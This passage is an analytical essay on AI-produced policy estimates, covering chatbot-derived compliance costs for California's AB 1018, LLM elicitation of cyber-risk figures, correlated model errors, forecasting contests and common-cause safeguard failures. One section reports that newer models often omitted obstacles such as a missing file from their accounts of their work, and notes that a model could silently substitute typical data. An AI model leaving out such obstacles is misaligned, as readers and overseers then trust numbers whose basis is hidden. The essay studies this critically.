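which are almost exactly the published figures. The same recipe reproduces the $18–28 billion that he gave for California's automated-decision rule. It counts the decade twice, because it treats the cost of all ten years as if businesses had to pay it again every year. Done correctly, the present value for risk assessments is about $460–710 million.

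The AB 1018 totals probably contain the same mistake. Dividing $8.3 million by 9.16 gives about $906,000, or $91,000 a year, which is plausible for a developer whose first year costs up to $132,000. The range of $2–6 million would shrink to roughly $220,000–650,000. The ratio between the highest and lowest estimates would not change, because the mistake inflates them all by the same factor. If this explanation is right, the largest arithmetic error in the series occurred after the chatbots answered.

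**Number of firms.** Rinehart asked each model to list the kinds of business the bill would cover and match them to government industry codes. As the table shows, Claude listed almost five times as many kinds as Gemini. The entries also varied in breadth. One was a six-digit code for pharmaceutical companies, while Gemini's "31-33" covers all of manufacturing. California doesn't publish business counts at the finest level, so Rinehart's program put each entry in the narrowest category that had a count. If a model named one narrow trade, the count could therefore include every business in a much broader category. Rinehart acknowledged this and wrote that the estimates "are sure to be higher than actual impact".

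He also describes the state's figures as establishment data. In official statistics an establishment is usually a single workplace, so a bank with 200 branches counts 200 times. The bank would probably run one compliance programme for all its branches, but the multiplication counts a separate one for each.

For each industry, Rinehart multiplied the cost per firm by the number of businesses. Where a model predicted that an industry would both develop and deploy systems, he added the two costs. He then repeated the calculation assuming that only 5% of the businesses would have to comply, a figure he called "a blunt measure". Even with that assumption, he put the ten-year cost at "billions to low trillions" of dollars.

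California's economy produced about $4.1 trillion of goods and services in 2024. A cost of $1 trillion over ten years averages $100 billion a year, or about 2.4% of that output. The state estimated that its whole package of new privacy rules, including cybersecurity audits, would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. By the $1 trillion estimate, AB 1018 would have cost about 30 times that much per year on average.

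The number of businesses is another check on the total. At $6 million each, $1 trillion requires about 167,000 businesses. If those are 5% of the businesses in the affected industries, the industries contain 3.3 million businesses, but California has at most about two million workplaces with employees. The trillions must therefore come from using the highest costs per firm, adding developer and deployer costs, or counting some businesses more than once. Correcting the ten-year mistake alone would reduce $1 trillion to about $110 billion.

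The lower end of the range gets less attention but matters as much. A few billion dollars over ten years is a few hundred million a year, which is ordinary for a regulation covering much of a large state's economy. A legislator who considered the whole range would learn only that the bill might cost about as much as other rules or a thousand times more.

### Costs without benefits

Rinehart asked at what point the costs of requiring human oversight outweigh the benefits, and wrote that his figures "suggest we may already be approaching that threshold". He had no estimate of the benefits, which he would need to find that point. Like DOGE's savings figure, his estimate leaves out what a rule achieves, so any rule that requires work will appear as a loss.

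California legislators had a reason for the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* (2025) notes that many automated decisions have low stakes but that some affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources. If a faulty score keeps an applicant from renting a flat, the right to correct it benefits the applicant and may also benefit the landlord, who would otherwise lose a good tenant. These gains are hard to estimate and might be small. Rinehart argued that the requirements could harm the people they were meant to protect, for instance if a community bank gave up automated credit scoring and made fewer loans. His total leaves out both these losses and the gains.

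The calculation also lacks a proper baseline. Rinehart notes that California's privacy agency had already approved rules on automated decisions and that AB 1018 would significantly expand them. Some businesses would therefore have had to write notices and change their systems even if the bill failed, but the calculation attributes all the hours the models listed to the bill. The state's economists had tried to avoid this problem when they assessed the privacy rules. They based their figures for automated decisions on what they called the "regulatory delta", the difference the new rules would make.

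Some of the choices are value judgments. One is the discount rate, but over ten years it lowers the total of equal yearly costs by only about 8% at a 2% rate and about 25% at 7%, which is minor beside a 13.4-fold spread. A more important judgment is what to count as a loss. The estimate includes every dollar an employer spends on explaining a rejection but gives no weight to the applicant's interest in knowing the reason.

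### The weakness of official estimates

Rinehart had good reason to look for an alternative to official figures. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 government estimates of how much time and money paperwork costs the public. As AEI recounts, 76 of them did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, another was too high by more than 12 million hours, and the agencies' own reviews had missed significant errors. Many of the estimates relied on the personal judgment of the analyst in charge of the form.

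California's figures have similar weak points. Its economists estimated 120 hours for a risk assessment after talking with people in the industry. They used a wage of $56.40 an hour, the simple average for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which in effect assumes that each group does a third of the work. Rinehart fairly objected, without relying on a chatbot, that a small business might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour instead, which would raise the cost of an assessment from $6,768 to $17,760.

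The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also objected to the federal figure of 5,000 hours, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security that it was far too low. They represent companies that would have to do the reporting, so they have an incentive to say this, but they also know more than the Bureau about how such companies work.

Official estimates can also be far higher than the models'. In the state's analysis of AB 1018, which Rinehart quotes, the University of California's hospital system, UC Health, expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that, many times his $2–6 million per firm over a decade. UC Health is a very large organisation and may have been cautious or had its own reasons to give a high number. Even so, its estimate shows that a single cost per firm is of little use for a bill that covers both hospital systems and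 small employers. A realistic model would need different costs for different sizes of firm. Rinehart planned to do something like this by matching the roles he gives the models to data about the businesses in each market.

In all of these comparisons, both the official figure and the model's are estimates, not measurements. To find out which is more accurate, someone would have to ask the models about rules that have been in force for some years and compare the answers with records of the time businesses actually spent. Rinehart did not do this. He called the March estimates "heroic" and offered the models as a "gut check", which is a reasonable use for them. Their answers can give an analyst reason to recheck a suspiciously low official number, but they can't show that the number is wrong.

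### Where the figures went

The caveats became fewer as the figures were repeated. In March, Rinehart wrote that official projections "may be overly optimistic". In June he quoted those words as something he had found in previous work. In September he attached warnings to the AB 1018 totals, telling readers he didn't want to dwell on such rough numbers.

Rinehart presented results from the series in written testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 18 November 2025. *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that Congress should stop states from passing a patchwork of AI laws. It describes the method in two sentences and gives estimates of 1,070–2,810 hours for the RAISE Act and $2–6 million per firm for AB 1018. It omits the 13.4-fold spread, the errors he had flagged in the transcripts, and the estimates in the trillions, which he may have trusted less.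 The per-firm range it includes is probably about nine times too high. Rinehart also suggested that Congress build such models for its own use, starting with a pilot project.

The testimony is the clearest case of the figures reaching legislators, and Rinehart delivered them himself. The bill's main opponents in California seem not to have used them. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2025) that businesses would face "billions in cost". It cited the Senate's fiscal analysis for the cost to the state but gave no source for the billions. Rinehart's article had similar numbers, but the alert doesn't mention him, and a lobbyist could easily have come up with "billions" without a chatbot. A year later, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) conceded that amendments had reduced some of the costs, but called the rest "still significant"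 and gave no figure.

Three days after Rinehart's article appeared, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan postponed her bill, AB 1018, until 2026 to allow more time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to technology companies' concerns. Since the bill already faced so much opposition, there is little reason to think the estimate was decisive.

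The estimate was already out of date when Rinehart published it. The models had read the 17 July version of the bill, and the Senate had amended it on 5 September, four days before publication. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) lists two more Senate amendments in August 2026. The final text expressly excludes spreadsheets. A year earlier, to show how far the bill reached, Rinehart had twice cited the State Water Board's warning that it might cover Excel workbooks. An estimate that takes minutes to produce has an advantage over an official study because it could be rerun after every amendment, but his $2–6 million was still the figure before Congress two months after the September amendment.

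The bill died when the session ended without a final vote. CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026) lists it as failing to advance and records that the governor signed SB 947, a narrower law on automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. Companies there will now be able to count the hours they actually spend on compliance, and someone could compare those with the models' estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours.

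## Where an AI's probabilities and effect sizes come from

Rinehart published enough for readers to tell the chatbots' guesses from the state's data. Without such a record, telling them apart is hard, because an LLM can obtain a number in several ways and readers can't tell from the number alone which one it used.

### Recall, search, calculation and judgment

The plant memo's 5% failure rate may have come from the model's training data. Engineering handbooks and accident reports contain many failure rates, and a model trained on them can reproduce a typical one. The model usually can't trace the figure to a source, so the 5% might be for a different kind of valve, be thirty years old, or be a blend of several rates.

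An agent could instead search for a published rate. A reader can then check the rate in the source document, though that document may describe equipment in another industry.

If the requester supplies maintenance records, the model can calculate the plant's own failure rate. Six failures in 120 tests give a rate of 5%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 10%. Because the memo cubes the rate, its estimate of releases would be 125 times higher at 10% than at 2%.

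Or the model may have had only a general sense of how reliable such equipment is, and made a judgment on the spot. Such a judgment still has some value. Engineers do the same when data are missing, and risk analysts have a formal version called elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts, or from models told to act as experts.

"Each safeguard fails about 5% of the time" would read naturally in all four cases, so the wording doesn't show where the number came from. An agent's log of searches and commands is better evidence of the number's origin than the model's own explanation, but a requester who pastes the memo into a submission will probably not include the log.

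The data can also go missing without the reader knowing. If the requester attaches the maintenance records but the file doesn't open, a model could use a typical rate from its training and write the same sentence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The finding doesn't show that the models invented replacement data, but a reader who doesn't know that the file failed to open has no reason to doubt the 5%.

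### SaferAI's cyber-risk estimates

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has compared human and LLM judgments of the same quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They wanted to know how much more damage attackers could do with AI's help. Each risk model multiplies four factors:

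expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The team used incident data and expert review to set baseline values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then needed to know how much each factor would rise if attackers had an AI of a given ability, measured by the hardest task the AI could solve in a standard set of hacking tests. Nobody has measured that relationship, so the team had to elicit estimates of it.

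The study approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and even that required 50 estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of AI ability). Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

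In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) relied on an LLM for the other eight scenarios because few people know both AI and the field at risk. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each describing a cybersecurity expert with a different background, and had each persona work through the problem step by step. They used only one round because a second made little difference. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

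The LLM and the human experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. Because the factors are multiplied together, these gaps also affected the total, and in some cases the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the LLM's.

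The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because probabilities can't exceed 100% and the prompt supplied the baseline value, which left little room to disagree. The human experts also differed from one another far more about quantities than about probabilities.

The five personas disagreed with each other less than the nine people did. Their uncertainty about the total also failed to widen as the hypothetical AI became more capable, whereas the humans' did. This affects more than the error bars. SaferAI converted each estimate of a quantity into a distribution with the mean

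μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million. An estimator who keeps the $2 million but narrows the range to $1–3 million has halved the mean without changing the best guess. Murray and colleagues think this partly explains an odd result, in which current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The LLM had also reasoned that today's AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way.

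The LLM also sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for a harder task. This was inconsistent, because the prompt stated that the AI could solve every task up to and including the one described. The LLM may have reacted to how relevant a particular task was to the attack, or SaferAI may have ranked the tasks incorrectly. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which made it easier to stay consistent, but they also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

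This doesn't settle whether the LLM or the humans were closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true values and the nine experts were a convenience sample. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them to compare risks and track their direction. Even the trends need some care, because the gap between the LLM's estimates and the humans' grew with the ability of the AI being assessed. If the humans are right, the LLM's figures understate how fast the risk increases.

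A different model might have estimated too high instead of too low. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1; Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's study. Both models' probabilities were again close to the human experts'. For the number of attackers and attempts, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the human figures, while Opus 4.1's were above them for the more capable AI systems. Low estimates of quantities therefore seem to come from the model or prompts that SaferAI chose, not from LLMs in general.

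Lorenz and Fritz also tested LLM panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tests and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by only about five percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between predicted and actual scores became negative on two of the three sets of tests. The accurate predictions had depended on what the models already knew about the named systems. A model's on-the-spot judgment may therefore be partly recall, and it can be much worse on a subject that the training data barely cover.

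### Dependence between the steps of an attack

SaferAI's risk models break the probability that an attack succeeds into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, but the steps usually aren't independent, so the analyst can't just multiply their separate probabilities. A company that is easy to break into is probably also easy to move around in, so an attacker who is already inside has a better than average chance at the next step.

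The network deals with this by asking for conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

Here P(s₂ | s₁) is the probability that the second step succeeds given that the first one has. If an attack stops at its first failure, success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, so conditioning on the previous step is enough, and the probabilities can be multiplied without assuming the steps are independent. All the estimates also refer to the same level of AI ability, which accounts for one reason several steps might become easier together. The plant memo, by contrast, uses the same 5% for each safeguard whether or not the others have already failed.

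The network still simplifies. When either of two techniques would be enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which assumes that the two succeed or fail independently. It also treats each step as either a success or a failure, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none.

The larger difficulty is that the estimator may not answer the conditional question it was given. Lorenz and Fritz found this with a SaferAI briefing, which stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the payment is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five personas on each model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, and their estimates were far too low. When the researchers restated the question explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every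 level of AI ability.

### Why ten personas are not ten experts

Eight of ten personas, running on two companies' models, misread the same line, and averaging their answers would not have exposed the mistake. Averaging improves on a single estimate only to the extent that the errors differ and cancel out. A persona can change a model's conclusions without adding evidence, and personas of one model share its training and its tendencies in interpreting text.

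The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n estimates has an error variance of σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum is nσ² plus n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1/n + r(1 − 1/n))

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance falls to σ²/n. For ten personas with a correlation of 0.8 it is

σ²(0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.82σ²

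Averaging ten independent experts would have cut the variance to 0.1σ². The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by about 9% with the ten personas, compared with 68% for the independent experts. Since 1/0.82 is about 1.2, averaging the ten personas reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent experts. A thousand personas would do hardly any better, because the variance can't fall below 0.8σ². If all the personas also tend to guess low, averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

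A panel like this also makes its average look much more precise than it is. The variance among the estimates averages only (1 − r)σ², or 0.2σ². An analyst who mistook the personas for independent experts would calculate a standard error of √(0.2/10) × σ, about 0.14σ. The correct figure is √0.82 × σ, about 0.91σ, more than six times as large.

The 0.8 is an illustration, but measured correlations can be higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 small open models 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. Letting copies of a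 model debate cut their disagreement by 93% but did not change their shared error. The models were much weaker than today's best, and the copies had no personas.

Personas add only a little variety. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel saw a summary of its own answers, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. In another exercise, the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the panel's average changed by three points or less. Two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

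Asking several companies' models is better than inventing more personas, but it isn't the same as asking unrelated experts. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, different models' errors still had a correlation of 0.59. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

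A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that gave the same plausible wrong answer often outvoted those that were right.

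### What forecasting contests show

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happen. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, because someone who gave every event the average probability would be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The best public evidence about LLMs comes from forecasting contests, but their scores measure overall accuracy, of which calibration is only a part.

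The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals won the next round by 0.26 points, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

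AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. No AI had won it before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who has been working with an AI forecasting company, withdrew an earlier judgment that the best LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test.

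So it is no longer reasonable to dismiss a probability just because an AI produced it. But the winning bots are elaborate systems. The spring winner ran several kinds of news and web research in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs, according to its maker's description, which Metaculus passed on. Metaculus's own bots, which use a single model, a news summary and a standard prompt, all finished outside the top ten that season. An AI asked for a policy memo in one sentence may do even less research. Adding more bots did not help. In the summer round, a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, presumably because the weaker bots diluted the forecasts of the stronger ones.

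Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits what the results can show. Good Judgment provides clients with human forecasts, so it has a stake, but the point is sound. The spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, closed within months. Such events get recent news coverage, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

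The plant memo's central estimate is one release in 4,000 years, but suppose the true rate is one in 400. The chance of 30 years without a release is about 99% at the memo's rate and 93% at the higher one, so a 30-year record with no releases would hardly help anyone tell which rate is right. Scores from forecasting contests would be little better, because annual forecasts of 0.025% and 0.25% score almost the same when the event doesn't happen. Yet the expected loss, and with it the benefit of the fourth safeguard, is ten times greater at the higher rate.

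Policy questions are also conditional. The plant's managers need to know how likely a release is with the fourth safeguard and how likely it is without, but they will see only one of those futures. They will learn little even from that one, because a single outcome is compatible with many underlying rates, as Lorenz and Fritz point out about attack probabilities. They also found that models and experts diverged on the questions whose outcomes will take longest to learn. When they repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's median estimates for 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6.

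### Policies with surprising effects

Policies that researchers have already evaluated offer a partial test of conditional judgment. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 of them, each with a published estimate of its effect from an experiment or a comparable method. In one well-known case, daycare centres began to fine parents for late pickups, and more parents came late. Four models answered questions about these policies under five prompts, ten times each, giving 8,000 answers.

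The models were right 98.7% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but only 69.3% of the time when choosing between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. On these harder questions, they did no worse on counter-intuitive results (69%) than on obvious ones (68.2%), although the paper's title suggests that surprising findings were the problem. There is some narrower evidence that the models favour intuitive answers. Asking a model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. The two cases with the lowest scores were also counter-intuitive. They were the daycare fines, at 39%, and laws allowing people to carry concealed guns, at 38%, whose effect researchers still dispute.

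Asking the models each question ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive questions only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models mostly repeated their mistakes.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more. The model got 72% of the harder questions right when asked plainly, and 94% when a template made it list causes and confounding factors. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53%, mainly because it then answered "no significant change" too often. Adding a made-up claim that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect lowered accuracy to 34%, about the same as random guessing. Accuracy also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the harder counter-intuitive questions right, and GPT-4.1 got 43.2%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study doesn't support a general claim that LLMs can't handle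 surprising evidence.

High scores on this test may not carry over to a new bill. All 40 findings come from published and mostly prominent studies, so a model could have recalled the answers, which it can't do for a law that no one has tried. Yanjie He doubts that the models relied on recall, because they did no better on the more heavily cited studies, and concludes that they know the findings but fail to reason with them. This is hard to establish with only 40 cases and with citations as a rough stand-in for what a model has memorized.

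The test also measures only whether a model predicts the direction of an effect, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the size. A model that correctly predicted that a fourth safeguard would reduce toxic releases would get full marks whether it estimated the reduction at 95% or 9%.

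## Multiplying safeguard failures as if they were independent

The plant memo multiplies 5% × 5% × 5% and concludes that all three safeguards will fail on 0.0125% of the occasions when the plant needs them. That is correct only if the failures are independent. If they are not, the memo's estimate of the accident risk could be too low by a factor of 40 or more, even if the 5% failure rate came from excellent maintenance records.

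### When separate failure rates can be multiplied

The general rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is, as before, the probability of B given A. The events are independent if P(B | A) equals P(B), meaning that A makes B neither more nor less likely. Only then can an analyst simply multiply the two separate rates.

The memo's calculation correctly starts with the first safeguard's overall failure rate, 5%. The second factor should be the rate at which the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed, and the third should be the rate at which the last safeguard fails when both others have failed. A maintenance log that lists each safeguard's failures separately doesn't contain either of these rates.

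Failures can be dependent even if no single event disables everything. Suppose the plant is well maintained 90% of the time, when each safeguard fails on 2% of occasions, and badly maintained the other 10%, when each fails on 32%. The average is still 5%:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05

Suppose also that within each period the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is then

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.32³ ≈ 0.0033

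or 0.33%, about 26 times the memo's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the badly maintained periods, which a reader of the average rate would never know about.

### What safeguards share

Electrical power is the most familiar shared cause. Seemingly separate protections, such as an alarm, an automatic valve and water sprays, all stop working if they run off one cabinet and it loses power. Damage to shared cables can have the same effect. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around the cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled backup emergency cooling equipment.

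Shared maintenance can also make safeguards fail together. A technician who miscalibrates one gas detector will probably miscalibrate the next one in the same way, and a manager who cuts the maintenance budget cuts it for every safeguard. Before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, the plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical cold. Workers had disconnected the flare that should have burned off escaping gas, and the scrubber that should have neutralised it was on standby.

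Copies of the same design also share its flaws. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, carried two identical guidance units running the same software. They failed within a fraction of a second of each other because the same number was too large for that software to handle. A second copy adds almost no protection against software errors of this kind.

People with the same training tend to misread the same alarm, and an operator who has misunderstood a fault will probably take the wrong next step too. Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely such errors are. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) includes dependence between actions among the things an analyst has to make explicit before calculating a risk.

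Failure rates usually come from random faults, so they are harder to apply to an adversary who adapts. A thief who wants the copper from an industrial site looks for a night when the guard is away, and may cut the power before touching the fence. The separate failure rates of the guard, the alarm and the lights are a poor guide to how often all three will fail when someone is trying to defeat them together.

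The event that creates the need for safeguards can also disable them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused then flooded most of the backup generators. The plant memo assumes that its plant needs the safeguards twice a year and that they are no more likely to fail on those two occasions than on any other day.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

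An analyst who knows nothing about how the failures are related can still put limits on the joint probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the version for two events to test whether an LLM's forecasts fit together:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because events can't happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. For three events, the lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus 2, or zero if that is negative. If three safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail together is therefore between 0 and 5%. The memo's 0.0125% is near the bottom of this range, and the top is 400 times higher.

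At 5%, the plant would have a release every ten years on average. A fourth safeguard that worked independently of the others would then be worth $19 million a year, almost five times its cost, whereas at zero it would be worth nothing.

A joint failure probability of zero would mean that the safeguards never fail together. Plants try to get closer to zero, for instance by forbidding staff to service two safeguards on the same day. But the usual shared causes of failure raise the joint probability, so the figure calculated by assuming independence is normally closer to a best case than to a middle estimate.

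### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to choose a value inside the bounds. In the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that hit all the safeguards at once. The remaining failures strike one safeguard at a time. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the chance that all three fail is approximately

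βq + ((1 − β)q)³

For the plant memo with β = 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)³ = 0.005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51%, some 41 times the memo's figure. The first term accounts for 98% of it. Even with ten identical safeguards instead of three, the joint probability would still be about 0.5%, because extra copies reduce only the second term.

Even a β of 0.1 makes each later safeguard much more likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed. The first safeguard fails 5% of the time. The second fails 14% of the time when the first has failed. The third fails 72% of the time when both have failed, because by then a shared cause is the most likely explanation for the first two failures.

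| Assumption | All three fail | One release every | Yearly benefit of the fourth safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0125% | 4,000 years | $47,500 |
| β = 0.1, fourth safeguard separate | 0.51% | 98 years | $1.9 million |
| β = 0.1, fourth safeguard shares the common cause | 0.51% | 98 years | $35,000 |
| Three safeguards always fail together, fourth separate | 5% | 10 years | $19 million |

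The second and third rows describe the same plant with the same accident rate, but the fourth safeguard is worth about 55 times more in one than in the other. If it has its own power supply, design and maintenance crew, it protects against the accidents that the first three let through. If it runs off the same cabinet as the others, it fails in those accidents too, and is worth even less than the memo estimated. Showing that the existing safeguards share a weakness is therefore not enough to justify a new one, because the new one may share it too.

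With the memo's other numbers unchanged, even a separate safeguard still costs about twice its benefit at β = 0.1, so the recommendation holds. It reverses once β exceeds about 0.21. The memo presented the safeguard as costing 84 times its benefit, a gap that looks too large for any reasonable change in the inputs to close. When the ratio is only two, the conclusion depends on details that engineers could dispute.

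The memo didn't consider separating the three safeguards' power supplies. If this reduced β from 0.1 to 0.02, the expected loss in the model would fall by about $1.6 million a year. That is most of the reduction the separate fourth safeguard achieves, and rewiring might cost far less than $4 million a year.

The weak point is the estimate of β. Engineers often start from 0.1 when they have no better information, and lower it if the equipment is diverse and physically separate. A plant's own records rarely contain enough failures to estimate β well. Even if β is 0.1, there is a 53% chance that none of the six failures in one safeguard's log had a shared cause. Regulators therefore pool reports of common-cause failures from many plants, but this mixes data from plants with different equipment and operating practices.

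The model is also crude because it assumes that any shared cause disables all the safeguards. In practice, two of the three safeguards might have the same manufacturer while a different two share a cable. More detailed models give each such group its own probability of failing together. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for the software in nuclear control systems, where components may share an input, a functional requirement or a design.

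### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, connecting them with AND and OR gates. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

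The study's team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, knew that safety systems don't fail independently. They put many shared causes, including common power supplies and maintenance errors, directly into the fault trees. A tree like this for the plant memo would have an OR gate at the top with two inputs, "the shared power supply fails" and "all three safeguards fail separately".

For dependence that they couldn't trace to a specific cause, the team used a compromise. They took the joint probability under independence as a lower limit and the smallest single probability as an upper limit, and used the geometric mean of the two. For the plant memo that would be

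√(0.000125 × 0.05) = 0.0025

or 0.25%, which is 20 times the independent figure and about half of what the beta-factor model gives. The compromise is better than ignoring dependence, but equipment has no physical reason to fail at a rate halfway between two limits.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked both the number and the executive summary's confident comparisons of nuclear risks with everyday ones. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found the treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. The group couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain the study had understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded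 the overall risk estimate as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. When the main water supply to its steam generators failed, the emergency pumps started, but no water got through. After a test two days earlier, workers had apparently left a valve closed on each of the two backup lines. Each line was meant to work if the other failed, but the same maintenance mistake had blocked both. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes, and a relief valve that stuck open did more of the damage.

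The accident at Three Mile Island also raised the study's reputation. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Although the regulator no longer trusted its overall number, the study had still identified the kinds of failure that deserved attention. That was possible because its fault trees were public and reviewers could dispute each branch, which they can't do when a memo gives only the product of its probabilities.

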